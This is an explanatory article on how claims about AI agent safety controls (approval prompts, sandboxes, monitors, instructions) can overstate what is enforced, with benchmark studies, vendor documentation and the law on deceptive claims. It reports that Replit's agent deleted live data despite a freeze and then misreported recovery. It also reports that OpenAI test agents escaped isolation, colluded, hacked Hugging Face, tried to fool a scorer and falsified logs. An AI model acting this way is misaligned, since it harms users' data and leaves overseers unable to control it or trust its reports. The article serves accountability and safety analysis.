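# Preventing overstated safety claims about AI agent controls

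## What does it mean to say a safety control is enforced?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools, with limited human involvement. A chatbot answers a question about flights with text, but an agent built on the same model can search the airline's database, book a seat and charge a card. Most agents today consist of a large language model (LLM), which reads and produces text, and a layer of ordinary software around it. The model chooses a tool and specifies its inputs, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) divides agents into general-purpose ones, which use broad tools such as a web browser or a command line, and domain-specific ones, which do a fixed job with a handful of tools, such as changing airline reservations.

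An AI agent can mistakenly issue a refund, delete a database or buy something nobody wanted. Developers therefore add safety controls, which are any measures meant to stop, limit or reveal an agent's harmful actions. Approval prompts pause the agent until a person approves the next step. Permissions determine which tools and files it may use. Isolation, or sandboxing, confines its actions to a closed-off part of a computer or network. Filters screen the text that enters or leaves the model. Monitoring records or reviews what the agent does, and a stop button lets the user halt it. Users of Google's browser agent can click Stop or take over the task themselves, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, users press Esc to stop the agent.

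Developers describe these controls to buyers in short sentences. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that ChatGPT's agent would ask permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". AARP, the US organisation for older people, repeated this to its readers. The sentence could equally describe a product whose payment software refuses to charge the card until the user clicks yes, or one whose developer has told the model to ask and whose model usually does.

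### Three questions inside one word

A sceptical buyer might ask whether a safety control is enforced or aspirational. This combines three separate questions. The first is whether the control is operating now, in the customer's version and plan. The second is whether anything outside the agent stops the action if the agent does not comply. The third is how often the control works, since some controls depend on a model's judgment or a person's attention.

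These questions can have different answers for the same control. A hard block on payments that a developer will ship next spring would stop every unapproved charge, but it stops none today. A line in the agent's instructions applies in every session, but if the model disregards it, the payment goes through. A second model that reviews each payment is already running and can block payments, but it misses some bad ones. Calling all three controls "enforced" will lead readers to assume each is as strong as a hard block that is already running, while "aspirational" will lead them to dismiss a reviewing model that may catch most bad payments.

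### Five kinds of control

Two groups of terms make claims about controls more exact. "Code-enforced control", "model-judged control" and "instruction" describe what is meant to stop the agent from taking a forbidden action. "Optional control" and "planned control" describe whether the control is running. A full description may need a term from each group, since a developer can offer a code-enforced block as an optional setting, or plan to replace an instruction with a code-enforced block. For the claim "the agent asks before any payment" to be true, a different fact has to hold in each case.

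In a code-enforced control, ordinary software outside the model applies the rule, and the model cannot waive it. The payment claim is then true if the software that moves the money refuses every charge without a recorded approval from the user. An unapproved charge fails even if the model misreads the request or is deceived by a fraudulent web page. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes putting the check at the retailer's checkout. The retailer would compare the purchase with a signed record of what the user authorised, and a ban on buying would stop the transaction even if the agent had wider access to the account. The software also needs evidence of approval that does not come from the model, since otherwise the model could authorise a payment by claiming that the user had agreed. The system in *NOMOS* (2026) compares each tool call with facts drawn only from real tool results and the user's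 own messages.

In a model-judged control, an AI model decides what to block or flag, so the control works at some measurable rate. The developer can truthfully claim that the agent asks before most payments, and can put a number on "most" after testing. Google's Chrome agent seems to have both kinds of control. In Google's description, quoted by 9to5Google, a fixed list of sensitive sites triggers a confirmation before the agent opens a bank's website, but the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or payment. Google similarly writes on its help page that the agent "aims to ask" before certain actions and "may ask" the user to complete a financial transaction in person. Google also lists buying something without permission among the mistakes the agent can make, so "the agent asks before any payment" would not be a fair summary of that page.

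An instruction is a rule that the agent receives as text, with nothing outside the agent to make it comply. A developer who relies on one can accurately say that the agent has been told to ask before any payment. *NOMOS* describes agents with payment tools that work this way. The rule that money may go only to known recipients is in the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the user's first message, and compliance depends on the model's own reasoning. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) identifies a further weakness. The tool accepts any call in the correct format, so a forbidden action succeeds without an error. A developer who has heard of no unapproved payments may therefore have had no way to notice them.

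An optional control works only if the customer or user turns it on. The claim is true only for users who have switched on payment confirmation, so an accurate version has to name the setting and its default. For instance, the code editor Cursor can open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode, but that feature is off by default, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. Other controls, such as a list of websites the agent may visit, come only with the Enterprise plan.

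A planned control is one that the developer intends to build or extend but that is not yet operating. If the control in the payment claim is only planned, the claim is false on the day of publication, however firm the plan, and the developer can truthfully state only its intention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) correctly presents a plan as a plan. Auto mode is a setting in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. In August Anthropic moved its individual and team subscribers to auto mode, and for enterprise and cloud customers it wrote "we plan to make it the default". Anthropic's glossary now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions generally, from version 2.1.283. The company therefore carried out its plan, but an enterprise customer who read the August sentence as a description of the product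 would have been wrong at the time.

### How agents behave when a rule stands only in the prompt

In a three-part study, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how far an instruction falls short of a block. They call controls enforced by code "symbolic guardrails" and those that rely on a model's judgment "neural guardrails".

Researchers compare systems on standard test suites called benchmarks, and the rules in a benchmark become in practice the working definition of a safe agent. A search of papers from January 2022 to March 2026 yielded 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of tool-using agents. In 49 of these (61%), the designers stated no requirements and expected agents to follow common sense. Another 19 (24%) set only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". So 85% had no requirement that anyone could check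 against a record of the agent's actions. Seven benchmarks stated checkable rules, and five gave too little information to classify. A high score on most of these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep a specific promise, such as asking before it makes a payment.

Next the team asked how many written rules software could enforce. They took the existing policies for an airline's customer-service agent (a benchmark named τ²-Bench) and an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench), and had language models write a policy for an assistant that handles medical records (MedAgentBench). Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that concerned the agent's behaviour, or 74%: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Of those 93, 95% needed only simple checks, most often a test of the details in a tool call, for example that the person cancelling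 a ticket holds it. A hard-coded request for the user's confirmation, such as a code-enforced payment prompt, also counts as simple. The rules that code could not enforce included keeping a neutral tone, not inventing information, collecting details in a set order, and offering no compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. These mostly call for interpretation, though the team notes that a developer can sometimes redesign the agent or narrow the rule until code can apply it.

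The third part was an experiment in which the agent had the full policy in its system prompt in every run. In one condition the code checks only recorded violations, and in the other they rejected the offending call.

| Test and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, policy in prompt only | Task success without code checks | Task success with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
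| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, dedicated tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, generic web requests | 39% | 64% | 67% (dedicated tools) |
| Medical records, hostile users, GPT-5, dedicated tools | 62% | not measured | not measured |
| Medical records, hostile users, GPT-5, generic web requests | 78% | not measured | not measured |

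The 62% and 78% come from tasks written to provoke violations, but the agent also broke a rule in 23% to 39% of the original medical tasks, which contained no such provocation. In another 10% of GPT-5's airline runs, the team could not determine whether a violation had occurred. With the code checks on, the violation rate was zero by design, because the software rejects every call that breaks an encoded rule. The informative results are the failure rates without the checks and the finding that the checks did not reduce task completion. Success rose in every comparison, though several of the rises were too small to tell from chance. The authors suggest that success rose because a rejected call comes back with an explanation, which the agent can use to try a permitted route.

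These numbers come from a narrow set of tests. A language model wrote one of the three policies, and no expert reviewed it. Language models also played the users. All the agents tested ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut airline violations from 52% to 20%, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 20% is not a fair estimate for a current product.

The more serious limit is that all three agents were domain-specific. Hong and colleagues found no benchmark with general, checkable rules for a general-purpose agent, and they consider such rules far harder to write when tasks are open-ended. An airline can put a check in front of the one tool that charges a card, but the maker of a browser agent has to recognise a payment on any website. We can't infer from the 74% figure how well that can work.

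*SOCpilot* (2026) adds a result from computer-security incident response. Given identical policy text, models from different providers broke the rules at different rates, and a code check brought those rates close to zero. Every violation in the main run concerned an approval rule, although the design of the test made that likely. Because the rates differ between models, a developer who relies on an instruction needs to test again after changing the model, even if the instruction stays the same.

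### How Cursor and Anthropic label their own controls

Some makers already draw these distinctions in their technical documentation. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* separates "deterministic enforcement", meaning limits that hold whatever the model proposes, from "non-deterministic guidance", which includes written rules for the agent. Cursor calls these rules "suggestions, not guarantees". It also warns that some of its software controls are limited. It describes the list of commands that run without approval as best-effort and not a security boundary, and gives similar warnings about the file that hides documents from the agent and the model providers' content filters.

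One setting can combine several kinds of control, as Cursor's *Run Modes* shows. In Auto-review, the recommended default since 29 May 2026, commands on the approved list run immediately. Other terminal commands run where possible in a sandbox, a code-enforced limit on the files and websites they can reach. Anything that cannot run there goes to a classifier, a small model that allows or blocks the action. Cursor warns that the classifier can make mistakes. When Cursor announced the feature in *Auto-review Run Mode*, it advised users who want strict control to pick another mode and approve calls themselves.

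Some of Cursor's documentation is out of date. Cursor still states that it requires approval by default before any terminal command, but a few paragraphs later it lists the default as Auto-review, which lets many commands run without a prompt. Its security page repeats the older statement. The claim "Cursor asks before running a command" is now true for a user who selects the Allowlist mode and leaves the list empty. It is not true of the recommended default or of Cursor's cloud agents, which run on their own machines and never ask for approval.

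Anthropic draws nearly the same distinction. It writes that permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model"; Claude Code is the software surrounding the model, Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the text file that holds users' standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen, because the model follows it most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile text. On browser agents, Google (2026) likewise tells developers that nobody can guarantee safety inside a probabilistic model, and Google describes Chrome's own defences as a mix of deterministic and probabilistic layers.

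A control described as "deterministic" may still depend on a model's judgment. Anthropic recommends hooks, which are handlers that the software runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call, and calls them deterministic. All hooks do run at those moments, but Anthropic explains that two of the five types then pass the question to a model. Suppose a hook runs before every payment and uses a model to judge whether the user seems to have approved. The safety claim about payments then depends on the model's verdict, even though the hook always runs.

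### Why code enforcement does not guarantee safety

A code-enforced rule can cover too little. Anthropic says that a rule against a command matches the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. It advises users who need a firm limit to turn on the sandbox. The University of Vermont's guidance on the same tool warns that a control on one path to a file does not automatically cover another. Permissions can also be too broad. OpenAI tells users of Codex, its coding agent, that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" its reviewing model should guard. In the payment example, a check on card charges would miss purchases on store credit and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, which would make the word "any" in the developer's claim false.

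Users also switch controls off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about terminal commands. Some may not realise they have done it. *Run mode not respected*, a bug report from a Cursor user, describes a checkbox on an approval prompt that changed the user's general setting, after which the agent ran commands without asking. Administrators of Claude Code can lock some settings so that users cannot override them, which partly solves the problem for companies but does not help people who install the tool at home.

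Sometimes the software has a fault, such as one Anthropic records in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.235. If a user pressed Shift+Tab while in the comment field of a permission prompt for a file edit, Claude Code discarded the comment and approved the action for the rest of the session. The permission system then applied an approval that the user may never have meant to give.

The main weakness of approval prompts is that they leave the decision to a person, even when the code works correctly. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of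 prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and testers in a practice environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so the real gap may be smaller. It would still have to shrink a great deal before approval prompts stopped more dangerous commands than the classifier, even if the prompts always appeared and the classifier sometimes made mistakes.

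The classifier's miss rate also depends on the test. It missed 11% of the commands in that study and 7% of the artificial attacks in a separate exercise with Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company. Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as the miss rate in real use, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The claim "The agent asks before any payment" can thus be true without exception while the prompts do little for a user who has clicked yes forty times that afternoon. Users might give each prompt more attention if they saw fewer of them. Hong and colleagues give the example of a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. A payment agent could work the same way, with code that caps what it may spend without asking and prompts the user only for amounts above the cap. The developer could then no longer say that the agent asks before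 "any" payment.

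## What do developers disclose, and how have their claims held up?

Cursor and Anthropic publish enough technical documentation for a patient reader to work out which of their controls are enforced in code. Most developers of AI agents publish far less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025, and found little about safety for most of the agents.

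### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The team began with 95 candidates and kept 30 agents that could act with little supervision, had a large audience or a major company behind them, and needed no software engineering to use. Twelve are chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. For each agent the team filled in 45 fields, 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites, papers and product demos, and a second annotator checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

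Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws) and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields, or 56%, compared with about 8% of entries in the other 37 fields.

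| Public record at the end of 2025 | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Documented sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model or agent and what safeguards the product has. The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers rely on a card for the underlying model. A buyer can't learn from that card whether the agent waits for approval before making a payment, because that depends on the software around the model. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, the same model could break a rule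 or be stopped from breaking it, depending on that software.

Some of the counts are inconsistent. In a case study of ChatGPT Agent, the same paper gives the number of agent-specific cards as two. The Cambridge press release gives 198 empty fields, while the paper gives 227. The press release also ranks browser agents as slightly worse than business platforms on missing safety information, while the paper has the order reversed. Small differences between categories are therefore unreliable, but the gap between safety and everything else is much too large for such discrepancies to explain.

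Staufer and colleagues describe the pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish general safety frameworks but selectively share the evidence needed to assess the risk. Half the agents come from developers that refer to such a framework. In the Cambridge release, Staufer says that many developers concentrate on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it.

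### What an empty field can and cannot show

The team did no experimental testing. It marked a field "None found" when it found no public information and used "None" only for a confirmed absence. The nine agents with no documented guardrails may therefore have some that their developers never disclosed. The researchers read only English and Mandarin documents. They acknowledge that developers may run internal evaluations they don't publish, and that Chinese developers, who publish few safety frameworks, may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

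The 56% figure shows that a buyer usually has no public evidence with which to check a safety claim. It is not a count of missing controls, because only two of the eight safety fields, guardrails and sandboxing, describe controls. The rest mostly concern tests and incidents, and an empty entry for known incidents could even be a good sign.

Filled-in fields also need to be read with caution. Staufer and colleagues write that ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, but they did not test whether the approval step ever fails, or what enforces it. A buyer could mistake the entry for independent confirmation of OpenAI's claim, when it only repeats that claim.

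HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, shows how a true description can mislead. Breeze requires approval for a new agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval. "Approval is on by default" accurately describes the set-up screen, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the finished agent needs approval to act. HubSpot also reports that an outside firm carried out a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

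Many of the controls that developers document are optional. Builder platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as modules for the customer to add, and provide little information about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 business platforms have documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing. The team found no way for users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, to step in once a task had started. Four agents, including those of IBM and HubSpot, run autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

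All of this describes the situation at the end of 2025. Cursor and Anthropic have both changed their default approval settings since then, so buyers should check any single product's entry before relying on it.

### Confirmation rates and marketing promises

A system card can disclose how often a control works, which marketing copy leaves out. If a developer promises that its agent will ask before taking risky steps, the useful number is the share of those steps at which the agent does ask. In its January 2025 system card for Operator, a browser agent later merged into ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that the agent asked for confirmation at an average of 92% of the risky steps in OpenAI's test.

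At that rate, an agent that took 25 such steps would fail to ask about twice. Yet OpenAI publicly promised that ChatGPT's agent would ask permission, without saying that it might sometimes fail to. A sentence such as "in our tests, the agent asked before about nine in ten risky actions" would have been as easy to understand. The 92% figure is nearly two years old and comes from a retired product, so it can't serve as an estimate for the agents OpenAI sells now. It does show that a developer can measure this control and publish the result.

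Google says its Chrome agent "aims to ask", so users can tell that the control may fail but not how often. Anthropic publishes block rates for the model that reviews Claude Code's actions. Those rates measure how often a second model catches a bad command, not how often an agent asks before an ordinary purchase, so readers can't use them to rank Claude Code against Operator, with its 92%.

### Replit's code freeze

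In July 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live data during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The customer, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent and had told it about the freeze in writing more than once. Nothing enforced that instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. The deleted data included records on more than a thousand executives. The agent then reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but this was wrong, and Lemkin recovered it.

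Lemkin set the freeze himself, and Replit had not sold it to him as a feature. In many software teams, the system that stores the code enforces a freeze by refusing new changes. Lemkin used the same word for what was only a text instruction to the agent. He complained afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company was rolling out automatic separation of development and live databases. This is a code-enforced control, so an agent working on the development copy cannot delete customers' records, however it interprets its instructions. Masad also said that Replit was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. That control was still only planned, and using it would be optional. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin's data but would not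 have enforced the freeze, since the agent could still have rewritten the application.

### OpenAI's isolated test environment

The most serious public failure of agent controls so far happened in a developer's own test systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them.

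In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", but also reported that the agents had got out. By "isolated", OpenAI meant that the environment was designed to give agents no direct internet connection and to let them reach the outside world only through an internal service that fetched software packages. OpenAI also intended most of these agents to work separately from one another.

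The agents' isolation from the internet and their isolation from one another failed for different reasons. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service, so a code-enforced control existed but was flawed. At first, they could communicate with one another without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had given the agents shared credentials for the package service, and in May some of them used those credentials to leave notes that others could read. OpenAI expected the agents to work alone, but no software prevented them from communicating this way.

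METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, confirmed the scale of the failure after sending two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. This matters for any company's claim that it "logs everything", because a log is poor evidence if the agent can alter it.

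METR's investigation has limits. It mostly covered one week, and there was so much data that the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It did not check OpenAI's own report or planned fixes. METR's findings therefore establish that the isolation failed, but not whether OpenAI had monitored its tests properly.

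### Monitoring that ran elsewhere

The main evidence on monitoring is OpenAI's own account, much of which is unflattering. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI explains that it had invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. These monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. A general claim that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning would have been true of much of its work that month, but not of those tests, where monitoring mattered most.

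Other monitoring did raise alarms. In late May an internal team found cases of forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A further alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the package service offline and repair it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios reported the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

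The June alert shows why a claim about monitoring, such as the word "monitored" in a product description, is incomplete unless it also covers what happens after an alert. The tool worked and staff reviewed what it found, but it could only inform them. They made the wrong decision, and the agents carried on.

OpenAI argues the safeguards in its released products would have done much better. In a test it built after the incident, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, a model that checks agents' actions, on records from the incident and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

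These results are encouraging, but a buyer could easily overread them. A hundredfold drop means little without a starting rate, because it leaves one failure in 1,000 if the rate was 10% and one in 200 if it was 50%. The last claim is about the August version of the monitor, and OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to improve monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour. It is less clear how well the July version would have done. All three results come from OpenAI's own analysis, which METR did not examine.

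The incident is also poor evidence that controls on released products fail. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, and the tests did not use the safeguards that customers get. Nothing in the record shows ChatGPT's agent buying something without asking. The controls that failed were those OpenAI used to contain models in its own laboratory, and claims about them need separate evidence from claims about the product.

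The fixes OpenAI lists are at different stages. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It was still putting more isolated sandboxes in place when it published the list. Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems is a goal it is "building toward". Until then, OpenAI instructs staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity themselves if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's wording distinguishes these stages fairly carefully, but a press summary saying that OpenAI "has introduced automatic shutdown" would not.

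### What California alleges and how OpenAI answers

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state law on unfair business practices and public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and described its monitoring as robust and its sandboxes as strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage. The state calls these statements misleading to customers and the public. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

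The state makes several claims that go beyond what OpenAI and METR have published about July. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The number is hard to judge without those details, because "lost control" could mean anything from one forbidden web request to another breach like the Hugging Face hack. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

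California and OpenAI contradict each other on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. In August it added that an internal alert on 19 July had started the investigation and that it linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later. The dispute affects OpenAI's credibility more than the case against its monitoring, because even on OpenAI's version the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion and eight days after the agents first got in.

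OpenAI's reply does not address the wording of its past assurances. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a fuller version of the statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company points to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These show that OpenAI was unusually open after the incident, but they do not answer the allegation that it had misled people beforehand.

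OpenAI's documents already support much of California's factual case: the isolation failed, the reasoning monitors were not running on these tests, and staff let a test continue after an alert. Whether the public was misled depends on what OpenAI had said about its internal testing before July. The incident would not contradict a statement that OpenAI monitors many of its training runs, but if OpenAI had promised constant oversight of its experiments, as California alleges, its August account would be strong evidence against the company.

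## When does an overstated safety claim break the law?

In the United States, an inaccurate claim about a safety control breaks the law if it is likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that affects their choice. That rule comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces it, and states have similar laws. California, Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI under such state laws this year.

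### The three parts of deception

Section 5 does not define "deceptive", so the FTC drew a test from its past cases and published it as a policy statement (FTC, 1983). It later restated the test (FTC, 2016). Under this test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

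The FTC does not have to find a customer who believed the claim or prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A developer can therefore break the law by making a false statement about a sandbox, even if no agent has ever escaped from it. But an escape does not by itself show that the developer misled its customers.

A company that advertises "Our agent runs in a secure sandbox" expressly claims that a sandbox exists and that the agent runs inside it. Many buyers would also infer that the sandbox covers everything the agent does, that it is on from the start, and that software keeps the agent inside. The FTC decides whether an advertisement implies such things by looking at the whole document, the placement of its phrases and the nature of the claim. If that does not settle the meaning, it asks for evidence of how consumers understand the words.

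A literally true sentence can fail this test. Suppose a developer says its agent uses a sandbox, and the agent does run most commands there but runs a list of pre-approved ones directly on the user's computer. Under the FTC's policy, a true statement is still deceptive if it creates a reasonable but false expectation and the seller omits the fact that would correct it. If reasonable consumers could interpret a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false interpretation.

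Complete silence is safer for the developer. The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even where the missing information would help consumers. A developer that never mentions isolation probably has no duty under this test to disclose that its agent has none, so most of the empty safety fields in the AI Agent Index are unlikely to be violations. The important exception is that offering a product for sale implies it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who hides a defect that makes it unfit has deceived the buyer.

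Who counts as a reasonable consumer depends on the audience. The FTC doesn't hold sellers responsible for outlandish misreadings, and its example is a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A software engineer may know that "sandbox" can mean anything from a separate machine to a limit on which folders a command can change. A shopkeeper who wants an agent to answer customers' emails probably doesn't, so the claim that an agent runs in a sandbox could be acceptable in a programmer's manual but deceptive on a sales page for shopkeepers.

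The FTC warns that accurate details further down in an ad may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. So a developer that lists the sandbox's gaps in its technical documentation still takes a risk if it advertises the sandbox without mentioning them.

Materiality would rarely be in dispute. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. It is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge. It would have less reason for such caution with an agent's sandbox, because most customers cannot inspect it.

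### Where puffery ends

Vague praise, known as puffery, usually does not create legal liability. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, or subjective claims about matters such as taste. For example, a developer's claim that its agent is "built with safety at heart" contains almost nothing that anyone could disprove.

Context can turn such language into a factual claim. The FTC rejected a puffery defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase reinforced other grossly exaggerated claims in the same advertising. Similarly, "secure" in the sandbox sentence might pass as praise on its own, but next to "sandbox", which names a specific mechanism, it suggests that the mechanism works.

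The table applies the policy to six invented products, each sold with the unqualified sentence "Our agent runs in a secure sandbox".

| What is true of the product | Likely result under the FTC's test |
|---|---|
| Software confines all the agent's actions, by default | Not deceptive |
| The same, but with a flaw that nobody has yet discovered | Probably not deceptive, since few buyers take "secure" to mean flawless |
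| The same, but the developer knows of an escape route and has not closed it | Probably deceptive by omission |
| The sandbox is off until the user turns it on | Probably deceptive, unless the claim mentions the setting |
| The developer has only told the agent to stay in one folder | Deceptive, because there is no sandbox |
| The sandbox will arrive next spring | Deceptive today |

The FTC also treats advertising as deceptive if it lacks a reasonable basis, so a developer that advertises the safety of a sandbox it never tested has a separate legal problem.

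### Zoom's encryption claims

The FTC has already applied this test to a technical control that customers could not see. In *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), the FTC alleges that since at least June 2016, the videoconferencing company had promised end-to-end encryption for every meeting. End-to-end encryption means that only the participants hold the keys to decrypt a conversation, but Zoom's servers allegedly kept keys that could have given the company access to meetings. The FTC also alleges that Zoom advertised 256-bit encryption keys but used 128-bit ones, and that it promised to move recordings to secure storage once a meeting ended but left some unencrypted for up to 60 days.

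Zoom encrypted its meetings, but the FTC objected that the encryption was weaker than the end-to-end encryption Zoom claimed. A developer might similarly call a filter that relies on a model's judgment a hard block. However, "end-to-end encryption" has a commonly accepted definition, while "sandbox" is much looser, so a regulator would find it easier to challenge "the agent cannot access the internet" than "the agent is sandboxed".

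Another part of the case concerned an approval prompt in Apple's Safari browser, which had begun to ask users for permission before a link could open an outside application. In July 2018 Zoom secretly installed a small web server on 3.8 million Macs to bypass the prompt. Its update notes mentioned only minor bug fixes. The FTC called the bypass unfair and the notes deceptive. An agent developer that quietly removed a confirmation step and described the update as a performance improvement could face similar charges.

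Zoom settled and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bans further misrepresentations about security and requires a security programme with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid nothing. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that the order did nothing to help small businesses that had no security staff and so had relied on Zoom's claims. The majority answered that more relief would probably have required a long court fight, and that the FTC could seek large penalties if Zoom broke the order. The case shows how the FTC interprets a claim about a control, but no court tested that interpretation.

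### SolarWinds and its website statement

A judge did examine similar claims in a case about investors. SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In late 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described strong password rules and limits on who could access which systems. The SEC alleged that internal messages showed that the company fell far short of both.

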